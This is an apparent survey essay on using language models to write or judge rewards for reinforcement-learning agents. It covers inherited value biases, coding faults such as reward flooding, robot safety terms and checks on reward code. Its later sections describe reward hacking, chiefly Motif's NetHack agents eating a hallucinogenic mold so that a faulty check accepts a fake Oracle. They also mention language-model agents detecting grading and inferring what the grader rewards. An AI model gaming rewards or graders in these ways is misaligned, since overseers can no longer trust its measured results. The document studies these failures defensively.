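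A language model can also be wrong about how to reach a goal. In one comparison in the paper, Llama ranks the message "There is a staircase up here" higher because stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon, though these stairs lead up. Such a mistake can make a reward worse, but it doesn't reflect anyone's values.

### Where a vase belongs

Du and colleagues tested ELLM's suggestions on household objects in Housekeep, a simulator of tidying a house. Tidying has no official rules, so the right place for an object in Housekeep is wherever enough people said it belonged.

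The language model's answers sometimes differed from these people's. It accepted putting a vase on the living-room table, which was counted as incorrect, and rejected keeping a pan in the living-room cabinet, which was counted as correct. Du and colleagues consider the model's answers reasonable and suspect that people disagreed among themselves. The model's answers may therefore have matched the preferences of one group of people but not another.

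The researchers' assumptions also entered through the prompt, which included three examples to show the model how to answer: a dirty spoon doesn't belong on a chair, a clean sock belongs in a drawer, and a mixing bowl belongs in a dishwasher. The last example assumes that the home has a dishwasher and that the dishwasher is a place to store things. Du and colleagues say language models encode "cultural conventions" along with common sense, and consider this an advantage for exploration.

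ELLM can also hide disagreement when it turns answers into rewards. A 51% probability of "yes" leads to the same reward as 99%, so an almost even split of opinion has the same effect as near-total agreement.

Motif can exaggerate a weak preference for a different reason. It ran Llama at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model's choices less random by raising each option's probability to the power of 10 before rescaling. If Llama would normally choose message a over message b 60% of the time, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 58:1 (1.5¹⁰), and Llama chooses a about 98% of the time.

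Motif turns choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two options' rewards is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. For 60%, this difference is ln 1.5 = 0.41. For 98%, it is about 4.05, ten times as large. The calculation is only a rough guide, because Llama writes an analysis before choosing and the network learns from many pairs at once, but it shows how a slight preference could become a large difference in reward.

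### Whose values the models reflect

A lot of evidence supports the second premise, though most of it comes from chatbots answering questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation that compared five GPT models' answers with surveys of people's values around the world. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later models, adding a nationality to the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81% of countries but did not fully remove the bias toward Western values.

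Post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, may add further preferences. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models with US opinion polls. Models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, high-income and well-educated Americans, according to *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

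*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison with people. They surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests and chose between four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone grieving a loss. The third was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

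The main analysis covers two dimensions of values, one running from traditional and religious to secular and rational, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, and used GPT-4o to judge which values each answer reflected. GPT-4o was right on 80 to 91% of answers with known labels.

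People's answers varied widely in every country, and the average person was close to the balanced answer. In English, all 21 models gave answers almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

The variation among people is partly noise. Each person's score comes from around 14 requests across both dimensions, while each model's comes from about 42, so averaging makes the models look more consistent. But the larger number of requests doesn't explain why the models all leaned in the same direction.

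The lean also varied by language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The published prompts for ELLM, OMNI and Motif are all in English, where the lean was strongest.

The models could produce other kinds of answers on request, so their usual answers reflect a default rather than a lack of knowledge. When the researchers took four separate answers from a model, at least one reflected traditional values 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time. When they asked for four answers at once that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

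Both dimensions come from a survey tradition whose own index doesn't measure the same thing in every cultural zone, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark that uses them. *GYROval* also warns that the dimensions rank societies in a contestable way, and it doesn't place models on a map of countries because model scores and country scores are in different units. The evidence that models have a narrow default is therefore stronger than any claim about which country a model resembles.

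### What reward models inherit

A reward model is a network that learns to score answers using people's choices between them. Chatbot developers usually build one by further training an existing language model on these choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the original model's values survive this training.

They examined ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the questions were about good things and half about bad things. The researchers then compared the ranks of words about agency, such as success and ability, with those of words about communion, such as love and friendship.

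The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about bad things. The differences were medium-sized. Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same human choices, but the Llama-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love".

To trace this difference back, Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models directly. Suppose Gemma gives a certain answer with probability p, and Llama gives it with probability q. The score for that answer is

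½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

The first factor reduces the influence of answers that neither model would normally give. The second factor is positive if Llama gives the answer more often and negative if Gemma does. Apart from constants, the second factor is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under the standard theory of training on human feedback.

For example, if Gemma answered "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 50%, the score would be 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. An answer that rose from 0.01% to 0.1% would have a larger ratio but a score of only about 0.001.

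In the real comparison between two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of any word, at 0.50, and "Love" scored lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The pretrained versions showed the same split between agency and communion, so the split began before post-training.

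Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. With a different dataset, around 100,000 choices removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma but didn't close the gap between either of them and models based on Qwen. Another group's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 choices, possibly because the group used a training method that preserves more of the original language model.

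These are single-word answers to abstract questions, and the reward models are for chatbots. None of the studies of values described here trained an agent to act, so they don't show how much a preference for "Freedom" would affect a robot or a game character.

Llama's preferences would reach Motif's reward through the training comparisons, all of which come from Llama. Motif's small network doesn't start from a language model, so it has no earlier values to inherit. More data makes the network a closer copy of Llama, whereas in a chatbot's reward model it brings in more human choices and can dilute the original model's values.

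This would be fairly easy to test. Motif, ONI and MaestroMotif all used versions of Llama, and someone could use Gemma to label the same pairs of NetHack messages. Comparing the resulting agents, including how they treat their pets, would show whether the choice of model affects their behaviour.

### The routes into the reward

Preferences can reach an agent's reward from several places, and different people control them.

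| Route | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The user | Asking for combat made attacks on the pet rank higher in Motif |
| Variables in the environment's code | The simulator's developers | Eureka can reward a humanoid's speed, but not how natural it looks unless some variable captures this |
| Pretraining text | The people who wrote it | Llama's idea of progress in NetHack |
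| Post-training | The model's developer and the people who rate its answers | The lean towards liberal, high-income opinion |
| Prompt wording | The researcher, often without meaning to | OMNI's definition of an interesting task |
| Final selection | Whoever writes the success measure or picks the winner | EvoNav's first-stage rules didn't measure time spent in people's way |

OMNI's judgments of which tasks are interesting depend heavily on the wording of its prompts. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues argue that language models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting because people write about what interests and bores them. But in Crafter, they tell the model that the player wants to learn as many different skills as possible. In BabyAI, they define interesting tasks as novel, diverse and worth learning, and they give examples in which new combinations of familiar tasks are uninteresting.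 By this standard, practicing one piano piece for a month would be boring.

The researchers' own labels also served as the main check, so the "human" notion of interestingness in these experiments is largely theirs. It is sensible for training an agent with many skills, but narrower than the word "human" suggests.

Even wording that seems neutral can change what agents learn to do. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version of Motif's prompt with nearly the same meaning. It referred to "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama to comment on its uncertainty. The game score hardly changed, but in the task of finding the Oracle, agents trained with the first prompt learned to hallucinate the Oracle, while those trained with the second went down into the dungeon to look for it.

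The final selection limits which preferences from the other routes reach the reward. Eureka keeps the reward with the highest fitness, so a preference that makes the agent worse at the measured task is likely to disappear, but one that doesn't affect fitness can survive. For example, if one reward produces a smooth run and another produces squat jumps at the same speed, a fitness function based on speed scores them equally. The choice between them then depends on chance and on what the model tends to write. Eureka's fitness functions are short and leave much of the agent's behavior unmeasured, so many preferences could survive this way.

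People who choose between finished policies, as in ICPL, can notice such differences, but they can only choose from what the model has produced. Results from Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that drawing more separate samples may not widen the choice very much, while asking for several different options in one answer might. They tested this on chatbot answers, so it would need a separate test with reward code.

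### When preferences affect only the speed of learning

A questionable preference does less harm if it only changes how quickly an agent learns. Potential-based shaping is appealing because it guarantees that the best policy stays the same, as long as someone supplies a separate reward for the task.

In practice, the preference could still affect the result. Training often stops before the agent finds the best policy. There may also be several equally good policies, and the guarantee doesn't determine which one the agent will learn. Suppose a robot earns the same reward for putting a vase on a table or on a shelf, and both are equally far away. If the potential is higher near the table, the robot will probably try the table first. Once it reliably puts the vase there, it has no reason to switch to the shelf.

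Eureka's and Motif's rewards aren't potential-based, so what the agent learns to do can depend on the balance between the model's reward and the task's reward. In Motif's Oracle task, the reward for reaching the goal is large enough to outweigh Llama's preferences. An agent trained on Motif's reward alone learns only to satisfy those preferences.

ELLM's suggestions can also be used temporarily. In Housekeep, Du and colleagues trained agents for 4 million steps on the model's suggestions and then for another million on placements people had chosen, so people's choices determined the final reward for placing the vase. ELLM matched or outperformed the other methods in this second stage, so a few disputed placements hadn't cancelled the benefit of the earlier training.

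An early preference can still have lasting effects if it keeps the agent from discovering something, as with the wooden pickaxe that Codex never suggested in Crafter.

### What changes with scale

Scale mainly affects whether many projects share the same preference. Suppose 100 teams each write a reward by hand, and each has a 10% chance of including some questionable convention. About ten teams will include it, and there is practically no chance that all 100 will. Now suppose they all use one language model, and there is a 10% chance that its default includes the convention. The expected number is still ten, but either every team includes it or none does. If every team does, users can't avoid the convention by choosing another product, and there is no product without it to make anyone notice.

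Real projects fall somewhere in between, because teams write different prompts and use different models. But using different models may not add much variety. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The 87 models from major labs were at least as uniform as the whole group.

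This test measures word choice, not values, but it raises a problem for the second premise. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data, so the models weren't simply repeating what people say. Their most common answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. Parikh examined models at different stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, shifted them most towards the shared answers.

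Some of the preferences in a reward may therefore not belong to any particular group of people. Klissarov and colleagues noticed another example in Motif, where Llama tended to choose longer messages, which has nothing to do with how anyone wants to play NetHack.

The claim that fewer people check each reward depends on which rewards need checking. Eureka generated up to 11,600 candidate rewards for 29 tasks. Reading them all at five minutes each would take over 960 hours. But most candidates are discarded during the search, and reading one final reward per task would take less than two and a half hours. Reviewing the rewards that people will use is therefore practical, at least when they are written as code.

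People still make the most important choices in many of these systems. They wrote Eureka's task descriptions and fitness functions, and those determine which rewards are kept. Eureka's rewards correlate weakly with human-written ones, which suggests that the model wasn't simply copying the benchmark designers, although a different formula can serve the same goal.

Prompts are easier for outsiders to judge than hand-tuned numbers. An outsider would struggle to say whether the penalties in the best hungry-thirsty reward were fair, but anyone can understand and object to an instruction never to prefer agents that collect gold. Language models can also let people who don't write code influence the reward, like the participants who chose a negotiating style in Kwon and colleagues' study.

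The fourth premise is strongest when the language model also chooses the tasks and decides whether the agent has succeeded, as in OMNI's kitchen experiment and OMNI-EPIC. In these systems, a person who reads only the original instructions sees very little of what the agent is learning to do.

Du and colleagues warn that language models are prone to harmful social biases and stereotypes, and that anyone who uses them as reward functions needs to understand and reduce the resulting behaviour. They suggest filtering out harmful suggestions, adding guidelines to the prompt, or having the model approve or reject goals from a carefully limited list. They didn't measure social bias in ELLM's agents, which only played Crafter and moved household objects.

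Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop flaws once a system optimises against it. They propose updating the model with new human judgements as training continues. This would give people regular chances to correct it, though the result would still depend on which people the developers asked.

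## Errors in the reward code

Some faults in a generated reward function are coding errors, unrelated to anyone's preferences. The code may reward the wrong event, read the wrong variable, or reward an intermediate step so heavily that finishing the task lowers the agent's total reward. These errors exist before training starts, so in principle someone could find them without running an agent.

### Reward flooding

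In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write shaping rewards for small grid worlds and examined how the rewards failed. One of the most damaging faults was reward flooding, in which a bonus the agent can collect at every step adds up to more than the reward for completing the task.

It doesn't take a large bonus. In the key-door-goal task, suppose the goal is worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the code adds a bonus b of 0.02 for every step on which the agent holds the key. An agent that picks up the key and never finishes collects

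b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ) = 0.02/0.01 = 2.

An agent that reaches the goal on its 20th step with the key gets the bonus 19 times and then the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. After discounting, the bonuses are worth 0.35 and the goal reward 0.83, for a total of 1.17. The best policy is therefore to keep the key and never reach the goal.

To find the largest safe bonus, compare these two plans for an agent that could reach the goal on its nth step. Both plans earn the same up to that point. From then on, finishing is worth 1 and holding the key forever is worth b/(1 − γ), so holding the key is better by

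γⁿ⁻¹ × (b/(1 − γ) − 1).

This difference is positive whenever b is above 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here. The distance to the goal changes its size but not its sign. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is 0.001. A time limit raises the threshold a little. With 100 steps left and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward for holding the key is at most 63.4 × b, so the threshold is about 0.016.

A potential-based bonus removes the incentive. If the potential is c while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the goal, then picking up the key adds γc to the reward and each further step with the key subtracts (1 − γ)c. Holding the key forever subtracts a discounted total of (1 − γ)c × (γ + γ² + …) = γc, which cancels the bonus for picking it up. An agent that reaches the goal loses the rest of the bonus on the last step, so its discounted bonuses also add up to zero. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the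 agent gets 0.495 for picking up the key and loses 0.005 per step while holding it, and it can gain overall only by reaching the goal.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Even the tightest circle, alternating one step with one turn, would earn about 1.0 in the long run, as much as reaching the goal immediately. Circles with longer straight stretches would earn more.

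Another function gave a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key, which is exactly the threshold. It also gave one-time bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, which should have favored finishing. Yet the agent succeeded only 29% of the time in a trial run of 500 episodes. The run was short, but a bonus that doesn't change the best policy can still slow learning, because the agent finds the bonus long before the goal.

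Flooding also affects language models trained with reinforcement learning. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 50 rewards from an automated search, three of which did far worse than the basic rewards alone. The basic rewards led to a score of 0.609 out of 1. One of the three gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, whether or not the answer was right, and the score fell to 0.172. Another subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning and added a point otherwise. Its name suggests that it was meant to prevent leaked answers, but it also penalised working the answer out, and the score fell to 0.105.

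### Misread interfaces and weak bonuses

Many coding errors are harmless because they crash the program. *Text2Reward* (2023) reports a manual check of functions generated for ten robot tasks. About 10% of the functions were faulty. Syntax errors and mismatched array shapes made up 30% of the faults. In most of the others, the model used the wrong variable or function, or one that didn't exist.

The error rate depends on how much code the model has to write. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), which introduced CARD, found the fewest crashes with L2R, whose model only fills in numbers, and the most with Text2Reward. In *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025), having the model study the simulator's code first greatly reduced undefined variables, and the remaining errors were mainly missing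 brackets.

A misunderstanding that doesn't cause a crash is more dangerous than one that does. In MiniGrid, the software behind Wang and colleagues' grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Some generated functions treated these numbers as compass directions, which could reward the agent for spinning on the spot. The functions also look up fields with a Python command that returns a default value if the field doesn't exist, so a bonus that depends on a misspelt field may never be given, with no error message. Eureka's penalty for lifting both feet also ran normally, even though it read the forces in two unrelated joints.

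The third type of fault, shaping too weak to matter, was rare in Wang and colleagues' audit. If the agent gets 0.001 for picking up the key and 1 for reaching the goal, random variation between episodes can easily hide the bonus. But an agent may also ignore a bonus because the condition for it is never met or because the learning algorithm is failing, and Wang and colleagues admit that this last case is hard to tell apart from weak shaping.

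### Refining rewards in grid worlds

The experiments cover nine grid worlds and four simulated control tasks. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function from a short description of the task. PPO then used that function to train an agent, for 3,000 episodes in the grid worlds. In the refined version, Haiku could revise the code up to three times before this training, each time after a short trial run. Each task had ten runs, each with a newly written reward function.

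The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes. It leaves out two locomotion tasks, which have no definition of success.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
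| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

On three of the nine grid worlds, a one-shot reward was worse than no shaping. In FourRooms, the hand-written reward was also worse than no shaping, so the problem there isn't specific to language models. Refinement made a large difference on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, a smaller one on several other tasks, and none on the hardest.

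The one-shot result for DoorKey-8×8 has a standard deviation of 47 points, which means that most runs either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained agents on all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance (95% interval: 66 to 100%), and the seed for almost none. On KeyCorridor, the function accounted for about half, with a very wide interval. In the two control tasks they tested, Reacher and Hopper, most of the variation came from sources other than the reward function, so a better function would probably help less.

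If success depends almost entirely on the reward function, generating several and keeping the best should work well. If each DoorKey-8×8 function has a 58.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%. Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 92.3% when they had Haiku write three functions independently and kept the one that did best in a trial run.

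### How much the diagnosis adds

After each trial run, an automatic check compares the average reward with the success rate. If the reward is above 0.5 and success is below 20%, it sends Haiku a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that the shaping may be too weak. A third rule is meant to detect stalled progress, but it applies only after more than 1,000 episodes, so it never triggers in a 500-episode trial. Haiku also receives its previous code, the results and a fixed list of common mistakes, such as giving a bonus at every step.

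Much of the benefit seems to come from the fixed list. Removing both the list and the warnings cut success from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Removing only the warnings cut it to 87.6% and 70.7%, differences too small to establish with ten runs. In the paper's worked example, the trial runs had success rates of 29%, 67% and 78%, so none of the rules could have triggered, but Haiku still removed the per-step bonus for holding the key.

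Extra training doesn't explain the gains. One-shot rewards reached 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8 and 54.8% on KeyCorridor when given 4,500 episodes, the most that refinement could use.

In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the one-shot version the same list of mistakes and complete documentation of the game's variables. They started each pair of runs from the same function and repeated the test with two stronger models.

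| Model | Task | One-shot with full prompt | Refined | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

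None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Refinement may still help, because the test had little power where the first function was already good. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten runs and the other six were tied. The two-sided p-value is 0.125, the lowest possible with six ties, and it becomes 0.75 after correction for six tests.

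The 86.7% result for KeyCorridor in the main comparison also looks too high. In five smaller reruns of refinement with the default settings in the same paper, each with about three to five runs, average success ranged from 35% to 71%. In one experiment, success dropped from 71% to 18% when Wang and colleagues removed the rule for stalled progress, even though the rule couldn't have triggered. Differences of 50 points can evidently arise by chance with only three runs.

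Refinement also had no clear advantage over a small search. In the search, Haiku wrote two functions, and the program selected the better one after a trial run of each. Haiku then wrote two revisions using only the results, and the best function went through full training. The search used no more model calls or episodes than refinement was allowed, and it reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement. Neither difference is significant. A more reliable conclusion is that models write better rewards when they have good documentation and a warning about common mistakes, and that testing more than one reward helps.

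### False alarms in locomotion

The rule for detecting reward hacking fails on tasks without a definition of success. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, the program recorded every episode as unsuccessful. Average returns in HalfCheetah were around 2,000, far above the limit of 0.5, so Haiku received a reward-hacking warning after every trial run. It responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

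Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has levelled off. The false alarms stopped, but the scores hardly changed. HalfCheetah's average return rose from 2,040 to 2,215, and Hopper's fell from 525 to 472. Given the variation between runs, these differences could be due to chance, so it isn't clear how much harm the false alarms did.

Hopper mainly needed more training. Trained for 1,600 episodes on the simulator's own reward, it reached a return of 882. The refined version with false alarms also used 1,600 episodes, but 600 of them were trial runs whose policies were discarded.

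### From simulation to physical robots

A robot can satisfy a reward function in simulation by moving in a way that would fail or cause damage in reality. One example is Sadikoglu and colleagues' robot dog, which dragged its hind legs. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem in *DrEureka*, which adapted Eureka for physical robots. Their robot, a small four-legged Unitree Go1, was supposed to run at 2 metres per second.

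Eureka selects rewards by their results in simulation, where straining the motors or adopting an odd gait can raise the score. The search therefore tends to discard rewards that limit such behaviour. DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt. For the Go1, the instruction includes a note that the policy will run on a real robot and requests for steady movement, a level torso at a height of about 0.34 metres, and smooth leg motion within the joints' limits.

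| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 m/s | 1.21 ± 0.39 m/s |
| Without it | 1.83 ± 0.05 m/s | 0.0 ± 0.0 m/s |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. This reward still produced the higher speed in simulation, so choosing between the two rewards by simulated speed would have selected it.

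The reward written without the instruction adds a speed term to penalties for abrupt actions and rotation, and has no term for torso height. With the instruction, GPT-4 multiplied terms for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The height term is exp(−5 × |h − 0.34|), so a torso at 0.20 metres instead of 0.34 halves the entire reward, however fast the robot runs. High speed can make up for poor posture much more easily when the terms are added.

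This is good evidence that the wording of the prompt matters, but the experiment compares only one final reward of each kind. The instruction also contains specific engineering advice, including the right torso height, so the experiment doesn't show that a general request to be safe would have worked.

A reward with safety terms isn't enough either. DrEureka also varies simulated conditions such as friction and motor strength during training, within ranges that GPT-4 chooses. With the full method, the real Go1 averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a setup designed by people. But when GPT-4 wasn't told which ranges the robot could handle, 15 of 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, often causing the controller to cut power to the motors, even though they had all trained on the same reward with its safety terms.

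Rewards written by people can leave out safety too. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated robot had to place a plate on a counter. The reward was based on the distance to the target, with a bonus for success. The robot learned to drop the plate because this reduced the distance quickly. Adding a penalty for damage led to gentler placement.

That penalty requires a simulator that can measure damage. *SLAC* (2025) instead uses one hand-written safety reward for all its real-robot tasks. This reward penalises large actions, sudden changes, collisions and excessive force while the robot learns basic movements in simulation. Ma and colleagues had avoided adding fixed terms to a finished reward because penalties that are too large can make a robot overly cautious. *SLAC*'s results suggest that fixed penalties can work, at least when they are part of training from the start.

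### Checks on reward code

The simplest check is to run the code in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do. Wang and colleagues disabled most of Python's built-in functions and tested each reward on dummy inputs. This process rejected 29 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts, including 14 from which it couldn't extract a function and 11 that tried to import a forbidden module. All three flooding rewards described above would pass such a test, because they are valid programs that return ordinary numbers.

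Some systems also check whether the code does what it is supposed to do. *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) has the language model write a test for its own function, though a model that has misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in the test. In *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a second model checks whether the code matches the first model's stated reasoning. This check could catch errors like Eureka's spin penalty, which shrinks as the object spins faster, but it would be less useful if both models misread a variable in the same way.

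Flooding is easy to test for without training. Someone could calculate the return for a recorded run in which the agent finishes the task and for one in which it stands still with the key, then reject any reward function that gives the second run a higher return. The tester has to think of the right bad example, but holding the key, walking in circles and repeatedly dropping an object would cover many cases.

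Logs of each reward component during training can reveal other problems, but a component's total depends on its weight and the length of the episodes as well as on the robot's behavior. DrEureka also taught the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, and between two rounds of that search the total penalty for abrupt actions grew from 72 to 808. It grew because GPT-4 had multiplied the penalty's weight by five and the episodes had become almost four times as long. Dividing by both shows that the average change in action fell by about 41%.

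Potential-based shaping prevents flooding even if the language model's estimates are poor, but the code has to set the final state's potential to zero. Hounwanou and colleagues tested their version on a three-state example with γ = 0.9, using potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward, and the best policy never changed. However, their results show that they hadn't set the final potential to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71 for the best policy, but the correct value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The best policy didn't change because the error added reward for finishing, which was already the best choice. With a final potential of −5, the same error would have made finishing worth 4.05 less, and the best policy would have been to stay put.

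Potential-based shaping also can't make a robot safer, because it is guaranteed not to change the best policy. A penalty for rough movement is meant to change that policy, for instance by making the robot run more slowly. Safety terms therefore have to be part of the task's own reward or be set as separate limits.

Another option is to restrict what the model can write. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as keeping the torso above a certain height. The researchers use recordings of expert movement to set the numbers in these rules and to remove rules that the experts consistently break. The reward measures how well the robot satisfies the remaining rules. This protects against badly chosen numbers, but so far the researchers have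 tested it only in simulation.

A person reading the code can find errors that all of these checks miss. DrEureka's final reward for turning a cube in a robot hand defines a coefficient of −2.5 for an angular velocity penalty but never uses it. It also caps the rotation reward at 2.5, although the formula can't exceed 1.25. Neither mistake affects training, but someone who skimmed the variable names would think the reward penalised fast spinning.

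On a physical robot, it makes sense to keep the most important limits out of the reward. *SOLE-R1* recommends external constraints and monitoring for robots whose reward comes from a model's judgement. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, coding agents use a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write a program that detects success, then improve it after people have assessed it. The program is then frozen so that the agents can't edit it while they improve the robot's policy. Separate limits on the robot's position and movement end an attempt as soon as the robot crosses them, whatever reward it would have earned.

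## How agents exploit a model's judgement

A careful reader can find faults in reward code before training starts. When a model judges the results instead, nobody has written down what makes it rate one outcome above another, so there is no code to check. An agent can still find faults in the model's judgement by trial and error, just as Randløv and Alstrøm's agent found that riding a bicycle in circles earned reward.

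Using a model also creates problems that a hand-written reward doesn't have. The model's guidance can make an agent capable enough to exploit a flaw it couldn't exploit before. When the agent is itself a language model, it may detect that it is being graded and infer what the grader rewards.

### How Motif's agents found the Oracle

Motif's success on NetHack's Oracle task looked like a breakthrough, since no method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. But the real Oracle lives more than five levels down, and Klissarov and colleagues found that the agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to do the following:

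1. The agent stays alive for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster that contains a hallucinogen. The game has hundreds of kinds of monster and generates each dungeon at random, so this can take a long time.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
3. It finds another monster and doesn't fight, even if the monster attacks. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like characters from other parts of the game, such as a yeti.
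4. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle. The task's success check accepts this, and the agent gets the full reward.

The check was a hand-written program that tested whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so a hallucinated Oracle earned the same reward as a real one. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that any simple score treats some very different behaviours as equal, and that training favours the easiest of them.

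### Misalignment by composition

Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. Motif's reward, which comes from Llama 2's preferences between game messages, generally led to sensible play. Agents learned to hallucinate only when the two rewards were combined. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own can lead to unwanted behaviour when added together.

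Both rewards probably contributed to the trick. Llama's preferences taught the agent to fight and survive, which it had to do to reach and kill the mold. They may also have encouraged it to eat corpses, because two of the highest-scoring messages ask whether the player wants to eat one. Refusing to fight goes against those preferences, since messages about hitting and killing monsters also score highly. The agent must have learned to refuse from the task reward, which is large enough to outweigh the reward from any number of fights.

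The task reward caused no trouble when used alone only because the agents never earned it, so calling it acceptable is a little generous. Its success check was faulty from the start, and a more capable agent might have exploited it without Motif's help. Testing a success check with weak agents therefore doesn't show that stronger ones can't exploit it. Potential-based shaping wouldn't have solved the problem, because an agent still gets the full task reward for a hallucinated Oracle.

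A more knowledgeable judge can make such a problem worse. The largest version of Llama 2 led to the most successes on the Oracle task. If most of these successes were hallucinations, as in the main experiment, the largest version also led to the most hacking.

### Rewording the prompt and repairing the task

The reworded prompt, which led agents to look for the real Oracle, means nearly the same as the original. Neither prompt mentions the Oracle or hallucinogens, so nobody could have predicted from reading them which one would lead to the trick.

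This may be because both routes earn the same task reward, so the agent learns whichever it happens to find first. Even a small change in Llama's preferences could then affect which route it learns. The evidence comes from a single pair of prompts, so it shows that the result is fragile but doesn't show that careful wording prevents hacking.

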